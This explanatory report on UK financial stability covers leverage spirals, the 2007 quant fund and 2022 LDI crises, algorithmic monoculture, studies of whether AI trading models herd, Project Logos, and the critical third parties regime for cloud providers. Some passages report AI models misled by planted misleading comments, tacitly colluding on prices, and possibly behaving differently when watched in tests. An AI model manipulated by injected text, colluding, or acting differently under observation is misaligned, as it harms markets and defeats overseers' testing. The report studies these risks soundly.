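Suppose two funds each have £10 million of their own money. One buys £10 million of shares. The other borrows £70 million and buys £80 million of shares, so its leverage (its assets divided by its own money) is eight. If the shares fall by 5%, the fund without debt has £9.5 million left and can wait for prices to recover. The other fund has shares worth £76 million and debts of £70 million, which leaves £6 million of its own. If its lender won't allow leverage above eight, it can hold only £48 million of shares and has to sell £28 million, over a third of its holdings.

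How far this goes depends on how much each sale moves the price. If every £1 of selling forces another 50p of sales, an initial £1 leads to £2 in total (£1 + 50p + 25p and so on). If it forces another 90p, the total is £10. If it forces another £1 or more, the selling continues until buyers step in or the borrowers have nothing left to sell.

In a crisis, a lender can sensibly protect itself by demanding more collateral, but if many lenders do this at once, they can make the crisis worse. Sarah Breeden made this point about clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers, according to The DESK's *CCPs’ micro-prudential framework can increase system wise risk level, Sarah Breeden says*. Margin calls added to market stress in this way in March 2020.

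Faster trading leaves buyers less time to arrive and rewards firms for selling before others do. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, modelled the choice between running (selling or withdrawing money) and staying. If, for example, running from a false alarm costs a firm £1 million and staying through a real crisis costs it £19 million, the firm should run whenever it thinks the chance of a crisis is above 5%. That chance is higher if other firms are likely to run, which gives the firm more reason to sell.

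Firms with similar AI systems might all reach the 5% threshold at the same time and sell before a central bank could reassure them. But the systems could also all predict that the trouble will pass, and hold on or buy. AI could therefore calm a small shock faster than people would but make a large one worse. Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that crises would become faster and more severe.

### The quantitative funds in August 2007

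In the second week of August 2007, several quantitative hedge funds, which choose shares with statistical models, lost large sums. They bought some shares and bet against others in equal amounts, so a rise or fall in the whole market should hardly have affected them. US shares rose on 7 and 8 August while the funds were losing money. Press reports the following week put their losses for the month so far at between 5% and 30%.

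Hedge funds keep their trades secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007) simulated a simple strategy of this kind in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* Each day, the strategy bought shares that had done badly the day before and bet against those that had done well. With leverage of eight, it lost 4.64% on Tuesday 7 August, 11.33% on Wednesday and 11.43% on Thursday, about a quarter of its money in three days. It gained 23.67% on Friday. Its daily returns for the week add up to a loss of only 1.72% (about 5.5% with compounding), but many real funds had cut their positions before Friday and missed part of the rebound.

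The economists thought that at least one large fund had sold its shares in a hurry, perhaps to cover losses on US mortgages. That pushed down the prices of shares that similar funds owned and pushed up those they had bet against. These funds then cut their own positions, which caused further losses. The rebound supports this explanation, because prices would probably have stayed down if the shares had become worth less. In a second paper, Khandani and Lo (2011) added that firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell had temporarily pulled back, starting on 8 August.

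The funds' portfolios were alike partly because their models had learned the same patterns from the same price history. Many funds also used risk models from a few vendors, including MSCI Barra, Northfield and APT, so shared suppliers could make portfolios more alike long before today's AI.

Crowding also encouraged funds to borrow more. As funds put more money into the same patterns, the simulated strategy's average daily return fell from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.13% in 2007. To match its 1998 results, a fund would have had to raise its leverage from 2:1 to almost 9:1. Until the crisis, a manager who borrowed less would have earned less than competitors.

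A crowded strategy can be dangerous even if nothing is wrong with the models behind it. Khandani and Lo imagined several large funds buying shares with odd identification numbers and betting against those with even ones. If one fund closed its positions quickly, the others would lose money, even though the numbers are unrelated to the shares' value. The economists stressed that their evidence was indirect and couldn't show whether the first sales in 2007 were forced or voluntary.

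### UK pension funds in September 2022

UK pension schemes owe payments decades into the future, and the present cost of those payments rises when interest rates fall. Schemes hold gilts as protection because gilts rise in value at the same time. Liability-driven investment (LDI) funds borrow to buy more gilts than a scheme could afford with its own money.

On 23 September 2022 the government announced a "mini-budget" that alarmed investors. Gilt yields rose by over 1 percentage point in four days, enough to cut the price of a 20-year gilt by about 20%. Most pension schemes had tested whether they could cope with a sudden 1 percentage point rise in long-term yields, but they faced a rise of 1.6 points, according to Pensions Expert's *BoE acted to prevent a gilt market fire sale MPs told*.

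The LDI funds sold about £25 billion of gilts over five weeks, mainly to repay debt. In *What caused the LDI crisis?* (2024), Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker compared gilts of similar maturity that the funds held in different amounts, so they could separate the effect of this selling from that of the mini-budget. They estimated that the selling caused about half of the fall in gilt prices. This is unusually direct evidence of how much forced selling can add to a shock.

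By the evening of 27 September, many LDI funds were close to owing more than they owned. Cunliffe (2022), then a deputy governor of the Bank, wrote in a letter that they would probably have had to start winding up the next morning. Banks that had lent to them would then probably have sold the gilts held as security, causing a "potentially self-reinforcing spiral". The Bank began buying gilts on 28 September, and 30-year yields fell by more than 1 percentage point that day, according to Professional Pensions' *Bank of England says lessons must be learned from LDI crisis*.

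Three firms accounted for 70% of the liability-driven investment (LDI) sector's gilt sales during the gilts crisis, according to Central Banking's *BoE paper explores ‘anatomy’ of gilts crisis*.

Pinter and colleagues argued that borrowing alone didn't explain the crisis, because the pension schemes had plenty of assets. The problem was that too little of the money was in the LDI funds that needed it. Suppose a scheme has £100 and wants to own £150 of gilts. If it borrows £50 itself and gilts fall by 20%, it still has £120 of gilts to cover the debt. If it instead puts £30 into an LDI fund that borrows £120, the same fall leaves the fund with £120 of gilts and £120 of debt. The scheme could use its other £70 to rescue the fund, but trustees may need to approve the transfer, and the fund may have to sell gilts first. Funds that served several schemes sold more of their gilts than those that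 served one, probably because it took longer to get money from several schemes.

If AI speeds up selling but people still have to approve the funding that could stop it, more firms may sell assets they could have afforded to keep.

The two crises show that similar positions, borrowing and a shortage of ready buyers are enough to start a spiral, but they aren't evidence that AI makes positions more alike. In 2022 the funds held similar gilts because the schemes had similar obligations, and giving each fund a different model wouldn't have changed those obligations. Economists also study these crises because things went wrong, so the two cases don't show how often firms hold similar positions without a crisis.

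Larger financial buffers can also make similar positions safer. The Bank of England thought the gilt market withstood the sharp moves of early 2026 partly because LDI funds had become more resilient since 2022. But it warned that a few hedge funds were borrowing heavily to make similar trades in several countries' government bonds.

### The theory of monoculture

Researchers use the term "monoculture" when many organisations rely on one algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a farmer who plants only one variety of a crop can lose the whole harvest to one disease.

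In *Deep Learning and Financial Stability*, Gensler and Bailey (2020) argued that wide use of deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, could make finance more uniform and more closely connected. Gary Gensler later chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Vereckey, in *This 2020 paper details SEC chair’s concerns about AI and finance*, summarised their argument that models built on the same data would make highly correlated predictions. Gensler and Bailey compared this with the 2008 financial crisis, before which much of the industry had relied on the same three credit rating agencies. They also worried that chatbots could give thousands of customers the same investment advice, even if professional traders all used different models.

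Danielsson extends the argument to supervisors, who may end up using the same models as the firms they oversee. If a model fails to detect a risk, the supervisor misses it too and may be reassured that the firms' assessments match its own. Danielsson also thinks that human judgements vary more than the outputs of AI models and so make markets more stable. That is plausible, but people have herded in many crashes, including the one in 2022, so AI makes herding worse only if it makes firms' decisions more alike.

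Monoculture can cause harm even without a shock. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms hiring from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own reviewer or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

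For example, suppose that only one of three candidates is good. The algorithm ranks that candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. A human reviewer's figures are 50%, 30% and 20%. If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires the good candidate unless the algorithm ranks that person last, so the chance is 80%. If they use separate reviewers, the firm that hires first succeeds 50% of the time. When it fails, the second firm's reviewer picks the good candidate from the remaining two 65% of the time, which brings the total chance to 82.5%.

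Each firm still does better with the algorithm, whatever the other one does. If its rival uses the algorithm, a firm has a 40% chance of getting the good candidate with the algorithm and 38% with a reviewer. Both therefore choose the algorithm and each has a 40% chance, although each would have had a 41.25% chance if both had used separate reviewers. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen under fairly general conditions.

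The loss in this example is small. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that firms choosing for themselves in this kind of market get at least half the total value of the best possible arrangement, provided each source of advice is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than wrongly. Without that condition, the loss can be much larger.

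Neither result measures the danger in trading, where two firms can sell the same bond and their sales change its price. The hiring model doesn't let two firms hire the same person, and it leaves out borrowing and margin calls. Its main lesson for finance is that firms can each have good reasons to choose the same AI model even if all of them would be better off with more variety.

### Do firms differ enough?

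The main counterargument is that an AI model is only one part of a trading decision. Firms add their own data and instructions, and their mandates (clients' rules for how to invest) and risk limits differ. *SEC’s AI-Driven Market Risk Worries*, an Institutional Investor opinion piece responding to Gensler, argued that the many human choices behind each firm's model make a monoculture unlikely.

The same forecast can lead to different trades. If a model predicts that gilts will fall by 3% next month, a hedge fund might sell now, an insurer that plans to keep its gilts until the government repays them might do nothing, and a pension scheme might prepare to buy at the lower price. A shared forecast needn't cause a spiral of falling prices as long as some firms want to buy what others are selling.

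Differences in design are less reassuring if they are small. In *Deep learning model fragility*, models still made similar predictions when their settings varied slightly. Different data or a different time horizon would probably matter more than different settings. But Institutional Investor also pointed out that traditional quantitative funds already share data and methods. That weakens the claim that AI creates a new problem, but it also means firms may be less varied than the reply assumes.

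Mandates and risk limits can also make firms act more alike in a crisis. One fund may sell because its losses have reached a limit, another because its lender has asked for cash, and a third because its clients want their money back. These funds might trade completely differently in calm markets, but all three sell when prices fall far enough. This can happen even if their AI models have nothing in common, because none of the models can stop the sale.

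The firms most likely to break a spiral of selling have spare cash, little debt and a mandate that lets them buy when prices are falling. They also need an independent view of what the asset is worth. Foucault's research with two colleagues found that analysts' short-term profit forecasts for US companies had improved, but their forecasts for two or more years ahead had got worse. The researchers linked this to new kinds of data that are mainly useful for short-term predictions. If AI pushes investors further towards short-term forecasting, fewer of them may be confident enough to buy when others are selling.

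## Evidence on whether AI models herd

Researchers have started to test whether AI models would make firms trade alike. Models from different developers often make the same mistakes, and more capable models tend to act more alike. But in a Federal Reserve experiment, AI traders copied one another less than people do. Nearly all the evidence comes from tests and simulations, because few firms let AI trade by itself.

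### How much trading AI does now

In their October 2026 survey, the Bank of England and the FCA asked about AI agents in the full questionnaire, which 105 firms completed. DIGIT reported that 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to do so within a year. Most firms kept people in charge of decisions.

| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
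| Carry out actions within set rules | 46% |
| Act with some autonomy, but need approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement | 2% |

The last row represents about two firms. No more than 9% of firms used agents to execute trades or expected to in the coming year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades, according to a Financial Times report summarised in November by 凤凰网 (ifeng.com).

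This fits the Bank of England's finding in July that trading firms used more autonomous AI systems mainly for research, coding and surveillance. The Bank said this was because firms find it hard to predict what these systems will do, and to set reliable limits on them, when markets change quickly.

Some money is already invested on language models' advice. Slides for Lopez-Lira's *Can Large Language Models Trade?* mention a portfolio that uses such strategies and has 50 million (presumably dollars) under management, which is far too little to move a major market.

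Using AI for research could still make firms trade alike. If analysts at thirty funds get the same wrong answer from one model, the people who approve trades at those funds may all approve the same one. Some of them will probably spot the mistake, and people act more slowly than a machine. But a survey question about agents that execute trades would miss these funds. The survey also counts each firm once, however much money it trades.

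### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Two good models will often agree because both are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer on questions that both get wrong.

The study used two sets of multiple-choice results. In the first, from the AI platform Hugging Face, 349 models answered 12,032 questions. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the second, from Stanford's Helm project, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, and the equivalent rates were 60% and 33%.

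Sharing a developer raised agreement between models by only about 7 percentage points in the Hugging Face data and 2 points in the Helm data. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement was over 13 points higher in the Helm data but only about 5 points higher in the Hugging Face data.

The link with accuracy may come partly from the tests. A very accurate model's errors are mostly on the trickiest questions, including any for which the answer key is mistaken. If the key is mistaken, two good models would tend to give the same correct answer and both be marked wrong.

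Kim and colleagues also simulated how shared mistakes affect a job market. Each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked people independently, only 0.3% would have got none (0.75²⁰). Applicants were about as likely to get at least one interview as if five or six firms had ranked them independently, partly because some of the 20 firms had drawn the same model. A fund trying to sell bonds could have a similar problem if the possible buyers all used AI to decide what to buy.

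A more recent test suggests that models still share mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the others often outvoted it. An investment firm that asks several models before trading may therefore get less protection against errors than it expects.

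There is also some evidence from finance, which is more relevant to trading than law exams are. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites one study in which eight language models' share-price predictions tended to move together, and another in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market, where people bet on future events, were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. If that figure refers to the variance of their average forecast, it implies a correlation of about 0.68 between any two of them.

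### From similar answers to similar trades

A shared mistake affects prices only if it changes what firms buy or sell. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. Their co-author Andrew Lo had studied the 2007 losses of quantitative hedge funds with Khandani.

The researchers gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios, which differed in the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. Each model answered every scenario five times, and the researchers averaged its answers. They then removed each model's response to the gap between price and value, since buying an underpriced asset is sensible and helps to correct the price, and measured how closely the remaining behaviour matched between models.

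Pairs of models that were more capable on general tests were more alike in their remaining behaviour. Sharing a provider made no statistically significant difference. The variance of this behaviour was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over more models could not reduce it below 0.010. An unlimited number of such models would therefore give only about as much variety as two independent traders.

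The seven models form only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the evidence for the link with capability is weaker than 21 independent observations would give. Some of the shared behaviour may have been reasonable, such as a response to the same analyst opinion. The experiment didn't test people on the same scenarios, so it doesn't show that AI models are more alike than human traders.

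Ross and colleagues suggested two reasons why better models become more alike. The models may learn the same patterns from overlapping data, or developers may push them towards the same kinds of answer by training them on what people prefer. The study didn't test which explanation is right. Either could make models from competing companies behave similarly.

The two studies suggest that sharing a provider adds less to herding than concerns about supplier concentration imply. There is probably a small effect, since Kim and colleagues found one and compared far more pairs of models than the other study did. But both studies compared different models, some of them from the same company. Fifty firms using the same model with similar instructions would probably act more alike than fifty firms using different models from one provider.

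Firms' instructions could offset some of this similarity. Lopez-Lira (2025) built a simulated stock market in which language models traded with different strategies, information and starting wealth, and found that they consistently followed the strategies they were given. Two funds could therefore use the same model and still trade differently. But if many funds tell their models to follow price trends, the models will probably all do so.

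AI traders may also act on their forecasts more reliably than people do. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that AI agents' trades very closely matched their stated expectations. People often hesitate or act against their own forecasts, which adds some variety to their trading. The paper also found that the agents traded more when they disagreed. If AI models come to agree more, a firm that needs to sell may have more trouble finding a buyer.

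### When agreement helps and when it hurts

Ross and colleagues then let models trade in a simulated market for one asset. In each market, all the AI traders used the same model: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. The other traders bought and sold at random. Trading lasted 100 rounds. The asset's true value started at 100, rose to 120 a third of the way through and fell to 90 two-thirds of the way through.

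The more AI traders there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value. With only AI traders, the average gap was about 1.3 for Gemini, 1.7 for Haiku and 2.1 for Sonnet. The models all traded in much the same way, but they had a reliable estimate of the value, so their similar trades corrected the price faster.

The researchers next gave every AI trader eight market comments in each round. The models still did well when the comments mixed ordinary news and opinions. In another version, all eight comments said the estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high and told the models to trade on a lower figure. When the true value jumped to 120, the models were supposed to buy, but the comments made the asset look worth less than 100, so many sold.

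| Model | Trades in the right direction with ordinary comments | With misleading comments |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 42% |

When the comments were misleading, adding AI traders made the market worse. When all the traders were AI, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times the baseline.

This is the clearest experimental evidence that shared information can turn helpful AI traders into harmful ones. But the test was very severe. Real traders rarely read eight comments that all make the same false claim and include instructions for acting on it. Firms also buy their own research, and some would make money by betting against the crowd. The comments might have misled people too, but the simulation compared the models only with random traders, which ignored the comments.

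Other simplifications make the simulation too mild. The experiment did not reproduce the margin calls that turned falling prices into forced selling in 2022, so a real market with borrowed money could suffer more from the same mistake. However, real markets also have rules to limit disorderly trading. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* found that none of the academic AI trading designs it rated included the controls those rules require.

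The experiment also doesn't show how much using different models would help, because each market used only one model. A useful next step would be to give the misleading comments to every trader in a market with a mixture of models, and then to only some of the traders. If prices recovered in the second test but not the first, varied information would matter more than varied suppliers.

*Dissecting AI Trading* suggests that regulators could use prompts to make AI traders' behaviour more stable. That may work in a simulation, but giving every firm the same prompt would give them one more thing in common. A prompt to sell less after a price fall, for example, could calm an ordinary panic but also delay a necessary correction.

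### Do AI traders copy one another?

Traders can also herd by following one another's trades. Economists test this by having people trade in turn. Each person sees the earlier trades and receives a private hint, which may be wrong, about an asset's value. In an information cascade, traders ignore their own hints and follow the earlier trades, so a few early mistakes can mislead everyone after them.

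Hansen and Lee repeated such an experiment with AI agents instead of people. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) report the results in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*.

| | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Followed their own hint | 46–51% | 61–97% |
| Joined a cascade | About 20% | 0–9% |

Every AI result showed more independence than any human result, which is good evidence that AI models are not especially prone to copying. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) also found that models behave differently from people in experimental markets, where human traders have produced bubbles and crashes. Regulators therefore can't assume that AI traders will repeat familiar human mistakes.

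But the experiment gives each trader a separate hint, which removes the main danger of a shared model. Suppose ten traders each follow an independent hint that is right 70% of the time. More than half of them will be wrong only about 5% of the time. If all ten instead use the same model to read the same news, and its reading is right 70% of the time, they will all be wrong together 30% of the time. A test for copying would not detect this, because the traders make the same trade without copying each other.

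Kim and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with Hansen and Lee's. AI models may ignore what others do and still reach the same wrong answer, because they have learned to interpret information in similar ways.

An agent that always follows its own hint avoids cascades, but it may miss evidence that the hint is wrong. For example, if several well-informed investors sell a company's shares, they may know something that the agent doesn't. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) points out that prices may move away from an asset's real value if AI agents can't work out what others know from their orders.

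The experiment also took place in calm conditions. Nagaraj and Lee note that no experiment has yet tested whether AI agents herd under stress. In their mathematical model, agents that pay more attention to one another during stress start to act together even if no outside event affects them all. The numbers in the model are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee describe fitting it to real market data as the main unsolved problem.

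Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting dependence on any single AI model before problems arise. That would reduce the risk of one faulty update misleading every firm. Results from Ross and colleagues suggest it would do less to prevent herding, because different models can make the same mistake.

### Why collusion is a different finding

Researchers at the Wharton School, a US business school, simulated AI programs that traded with one another. According to 凤凰网's summary of the Financial Times report, the programs could gradually reach manipulated prices by reacting to one another's trades, without ever communicating.

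In a simple version, two programs quote prices to investors. If one cuts its price, the other soon does the same, and both earn less. After many rounds, each program may learn that price cuts reduce its earnings. Prices then stay high, as if the programs had agreed to keep them there.

Herding needs no such learning and often loses the firms money, so evidence of collusion is not evidence of herding. A regulator would look for collusion by comparing prices with what they would be in a competitive market, and for herding by checking whether firms buy and sell together more than the news can explain.

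Jonathan Hall, an external member of the FPC, warned in November 2026 that autonomous trading agents could collude, make markets more volatile and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, as Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. A year earlier, Hall had told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time, according to Les Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. The statements are consistent because the earlier one was about current use and the later one was about what agents could do. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of research on AI traders, describes sudden crashes caused by similar agents only as "mechanistically plausible".

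### Project Logos

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) launched Project Logos on 4 June 2026 with the Bank of England and Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank. In the project, language models act as portfolio managers in a simulated market while researchers watch how they behave (BIS, *Project Logos*, 2026).

According to the project's poster, the researchers plan to observe the AI agents, compare them with programs that follow fixed rules, find out what makes them act alike, see whether they amplify shocks under stress, and explore ways to change their behaviour. The comparison should help show whether language models add a new danger or behave much like older trading programs. The stress tests could begin to fill the gap that Nagaraj and Lee identified.

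Sarah Breeden said in April that the Bank's testing would focus on herding that could worsen sell-offs, according to Insurance Journal. The work is also relevant to whether authorities need circuit breakers, which pause trading after large price moves, or emergency switches to limit or stop trading when AI models go wrong, as 信報財經新聞 reported in *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤*.

Project Logos was still under way in late November, according to Business Quarter. BIS describes it as a proof of concept and plans to produce the simulation, a framework for experiments, observations of AI behaviour and ideas for further research. The project will therefore probably give better evidence on how herding could start than on how likely it is in UK markets.

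In a speech in Portugal, deputy governor Breeden compared AI models to teenagers who lie about what they have done and behave differently when someone is watching. This could affect any such simulation, because an AI agent that recognises a test might trade more carefully in it than in a real market. The researchers could check for this by giving agents the same scenario twice, once labelled as a simulation and once presented as live trading.

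Real firms' agents will also have private data, clients' rules and risk limits. Project Logos may exaggerate herding if it gives every agent the same simple instructions, and it may miss herding if it gives them very different instructions when real firms would choose similar ones. The project will be most informative if it varies these details separately from the models.

### The measurement that would settle it

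The best test would compare real trades by firms that share an AI model with trades by firms that don't, on the same days of market stress. Suppose that on the ten worst days for gilts in a year, trades by funds sharing a model have a correlation of 0.6, and those by other funds have a correlation of 0.3. The shared model may then be making its users trade alike. If both figures are 0.6, news or margin calls are more likely to explain the similar trading.

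Funds that choose the same model may also be similar in other ways, for example if they are all hedge funds that trade over short periods and borrow heavily. Regulators would therefore need to compare the funds' trades before and after they adopted the model. A model update would provide another test, because it could change many funds' behaviour on the same day without changing their owners, clients or debts. If those funds' trades changed together and other funds' didn't, the model would be the likely cause.

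UK authorities already have part of the data needed to test for AI herding. The Bank of England used transaction reports collected by the FCA to show how different types of investor had changed their gilt purchases. The authorities would also need to know which model and version each fund used and how much it influenced each trade. Funds that used AI only for research would have to record this too.

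Real stress is rare, so collecting enough evidence could take years. A quicker test would give firms' actual trading and research systems the same past crises and record the trades they recommended. This would be similar to the experiment by Ross and colleagues, but would include each firm's own data, instructions and limits. Supervisors could then replace the AI model and repeat the test. If the recommendations still matched, switching suppliers would do little to reduce herding. If they became much more varied, dependence on the same model would be a large part of the problem.

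## How the critical third parties regime works

Since 13 July 2026, UK regulators have directly overseen some of the services that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle sell to financial firms. They do this under the critical third parties regime, which lets the Treasury designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the financial system. The law dates from 2023 and the detailed rules from 2024, but they placed no duties on any supplier until the Treasury designated one.

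### From a warning to a law

A bank can check its own cloud provider and pay for a backup, but it can't easily find out how many other banks depend on the same provider, and it can do little about that. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) began monitoring this risk in 2017. In 2021 it concluded that growing reliance on a few cloud and other providers could threaten financial stability unless regulators oversaw them more directly, according to HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024).

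The government set out its plans in 2022, and Parliament passed them as Section 18 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023. The section lets the Treasury designate companies and gives the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA powers over them. The three regulators consulted on their rules from December 2023 to March 2024 and published the final rules on 12 November 2024, according to the FCA's *Critical third parties strengthening UK financial services*. The rules took effect on 1 January 2025. Each regulator has its own set, but all three impose the same duties.

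### How the Treasury designates a company

Under Section 18, the Treasury may designate a company only if it believes that a failure or disruption of the company's services to financial firms could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how important the services are to activities essential to the economy or the financial system, and how many and what types of firms use them.

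A company whose software keeps three clearing houses running might pass the test with only those three customers, while one that sells meeting-room software to 500 banks and insurers might not, because its customers could cope without it. The Treasury can also consider a company's services together, so a cloud provider may qualify even if no single service would be enough.

The word "confidence" makes the test broader than it may seem. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (2024), which explains the rules to designated companies, describes a loss of confidence as the most likely way for an outage to cause financial instability. Banks can often work around a broken system or borrow missing cash, but restoring trust is harder.

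A designation normally goes through five steps.

1. The regulators recommend a company to the Treasury and say which of its services could have a systemic effect.
2. If the Treasury sees merit in the recommendation, it writes to the company and consults the regulators.
3. The company usually has three months to respond in writing.
4. The Treasury makes its decision, generally within another three months.
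5. If it decides to designate the company, it makes and publishes regulations. Neither House of Parliament debates or approves them.

The Treasury can also designate a company without a recommendation, or remove a designation that is no longer justified.

The quality of the regulators' advice depends on what they know about firms' suppliers. *The Regulators’ approach to the oversight of critical third parties* (Bank of England, 2024) explains that the regulators first consider how many firms use a supplier and how important those firms are, then what its services do, and then other factors such as whether firms could switch suppliers. In 2024 they still relied partly on one-off requests for data, because their planned register of firms' suppliers wasn't ready.

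### The first four companies

The Treasury designated no companies in the regime's first 18 months. The AWS outage of October 2025 drew attention to this. In November, Financial Institutions News reported that the Treasury Committee had pressed officials on why the process was taking so long. James Fairburn, the Treasury's deputy director of financial stability strategy, indicated that decisions would probably take about six months once the regulators had supplied a list of companies.

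The committee criticised the delay again in its report on AI in financial services, published on 20 January 2026. It found no progress on designating a major cloud or AI provider and said the Treasury had given no further information about the process, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance* (2026) reported that the committee wanted the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year.

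The Treasury made the regulations on 8 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *HM Treasury adopted regulations designating 4 cloud service providers* (2026). The Bank had published its Financial Stability Report the day before, but the report can't have prompted the decision if the Treasury followed anything like its usual timetable. On a six-month timetable, the process would have begun in January, when the committee published its criticism. Pressure from MPs may have helped, although the regulators could have been preparing their recommendations for much longer.

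HM Treasury named the four companies on 10 July in *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, which also includes their responses.

| Designated company | Response |
|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL | Supports the authorities' objectives and will comply with all applicable regulations |
| Google Cloud EMEA Limited | Confident that the regime can improve resilience and trust, "with effective implementation and meaningful industry engagement" |
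| Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited | "Fully committed" to complying with the oversight requirements |
| Oracle Corporation UK Limited | Supports the objective and will work closely with regulators and customers |

The Treasury published these statements in its own press release, where companies were unlikely to object. Google's statement was the most conditional.

Oracle is the least obvious company on the list because public discussion of cloud concentration usually centres on Microsoft, Google and Amazon. The Next Web's *The UK just declared Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle ‘critical’* reported a Treasury finding that two-thirds of UK firms relied on the same four cloud providers. The Treasury expects to add more companies over time but to keep the number small, which leaves open whether AI model providers should be included.

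### Designation is not authorisation

Unlike a bank, a cloud provider doesn't need the regulators' authorisation to do business, even after designation. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) explains that oversight covers only the resilience of the services that the four companies provide to UK financial firms.

Rachel Blake, the Treasury minister responsible, told the Treasury Committee that designation implied no judgement on the "quality, security or reliability" of a company's services, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026). The rules forbid designated companies from suggesting in their marketing that the regulators have endorsed them, or that designation gives their customers an advantage. Without this ban, a bank might choose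 one of the four designated companies because it looked safer, and the regime could increase concentration.

Banks remain responsible for their own suppliers. They have to check a provider before signing a contract, prepare for its failure and plan how they would leave. A bank with no backup for an important service can't use regulators' oversight of the provider as an excuse.

### What the four companies must do

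The Treasury designates whole companies, but most of the rules cover only their "systemic third party services", the ones whose failure could threaten the financial system. The Treasury's announcement and the FCA's list name the companies but not these services, so the public can't tell which parts of AWS, for example, the rules cover. A service can be covered wherever it runs, including in a US data centre, if UK firms depend on it so much that its failure could threaten the financial system.

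A designated company must follow six fundamental rules. It must act with integrity, act with skill and care, act prudently, have effective systems for managing risk, organise its affairs responsibly, and be open and cooperative with the regulators. The last rule applies to everything the company sells to UK financial firms, so the company can't withhold information about a problem from them just because the affected service isn't systemic.

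Eight more detailed requirements cover the systemic services.

| Requirement | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Governance | Give the regulators a central contact and make clear which staff are responsible for what |
| Risk management | Identify and manage anything that could stop the service |
| Supply chain | Manage risks from its own suppliers and take reasonable steps to make essential ones cooperate |
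| Technology and cyber resilience | Protect the technology behind the service and test those protections regularly |
| Change management | Assess, test and approve changes before making them |
| Mapping | Record the people, sites, technology and suppliers that each service needs |
| Incident management | Set a limit for disruption and prepare a playbook for dealing with incidents |
| Termination | Plan for the end of a service, including the return of customers' data |

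The supply chain and mapping requirements deal with indirect dependence. If a cloud provider relies on another company to cool its data centres, it should record this and check that company's reliability at least once a year. It must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the cooling company gives the regulators any information they need. The regulators have few direct powers over the cooling company, so they depend heavily on the provider's efforts to make it cooperate.

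The Bank mentions DNS in its examples of what a map might include, and DNS was involved in the AWS outage of October 2025. A map would show that many services depended on DNS, but probably not the software clash that caused the outage, which is why the companies also have to test their services.

The Bank expects providers to fix security flaws promptly but also to test changes properly, so they face the same dilemma over patches as banks do. It also expects providers to have a plan for when an update goes wrong, such as undoing the change.

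#### Limits, tests and self-assessments

For each systemic service, the company must set a "maximum tolerable level of disruption", which must include a time limit. It chooses the limit itself but must share it with the firms that use the service. If a provider tolerates an eight-hour outage but a bank can manage for only four hours without the service, the bank knows it needs its own way to cover the other four.

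At least once a year, the company should test whether it could stay within its limits in a severe but plausible crisis. It has to assume that something has already gone wrong, such as the loss of a data centre, a ransomware attack or a failure at an important supplier. The regulators can ask for particular scenarios, and the company should make some tests harder, for instance by setting the failure on a public holiday.

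The company also has to practise its incident playbook with a representative sample of its customers at least every two years. This lets it find out whether banks would find its messages useful, which it couldn't learn from an internal drill. But the rules don't require banks to take part, so the exercise could miss problems if too few do.

Each year the company submits a self-assessment of how well it is meeting its duties. The assessment must include any scenarios in which the company would exceed its limits, and the Bank warns against an excessive "good news culture". The company may offer certificates from outside auditors as evidence, but the regulators treat these cautiously because a certificate may show that a recovery plan exists but not that it works. Customers receive a copy of the assessment, from which the company may remove sensitive information.

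### Which deadlines have passed

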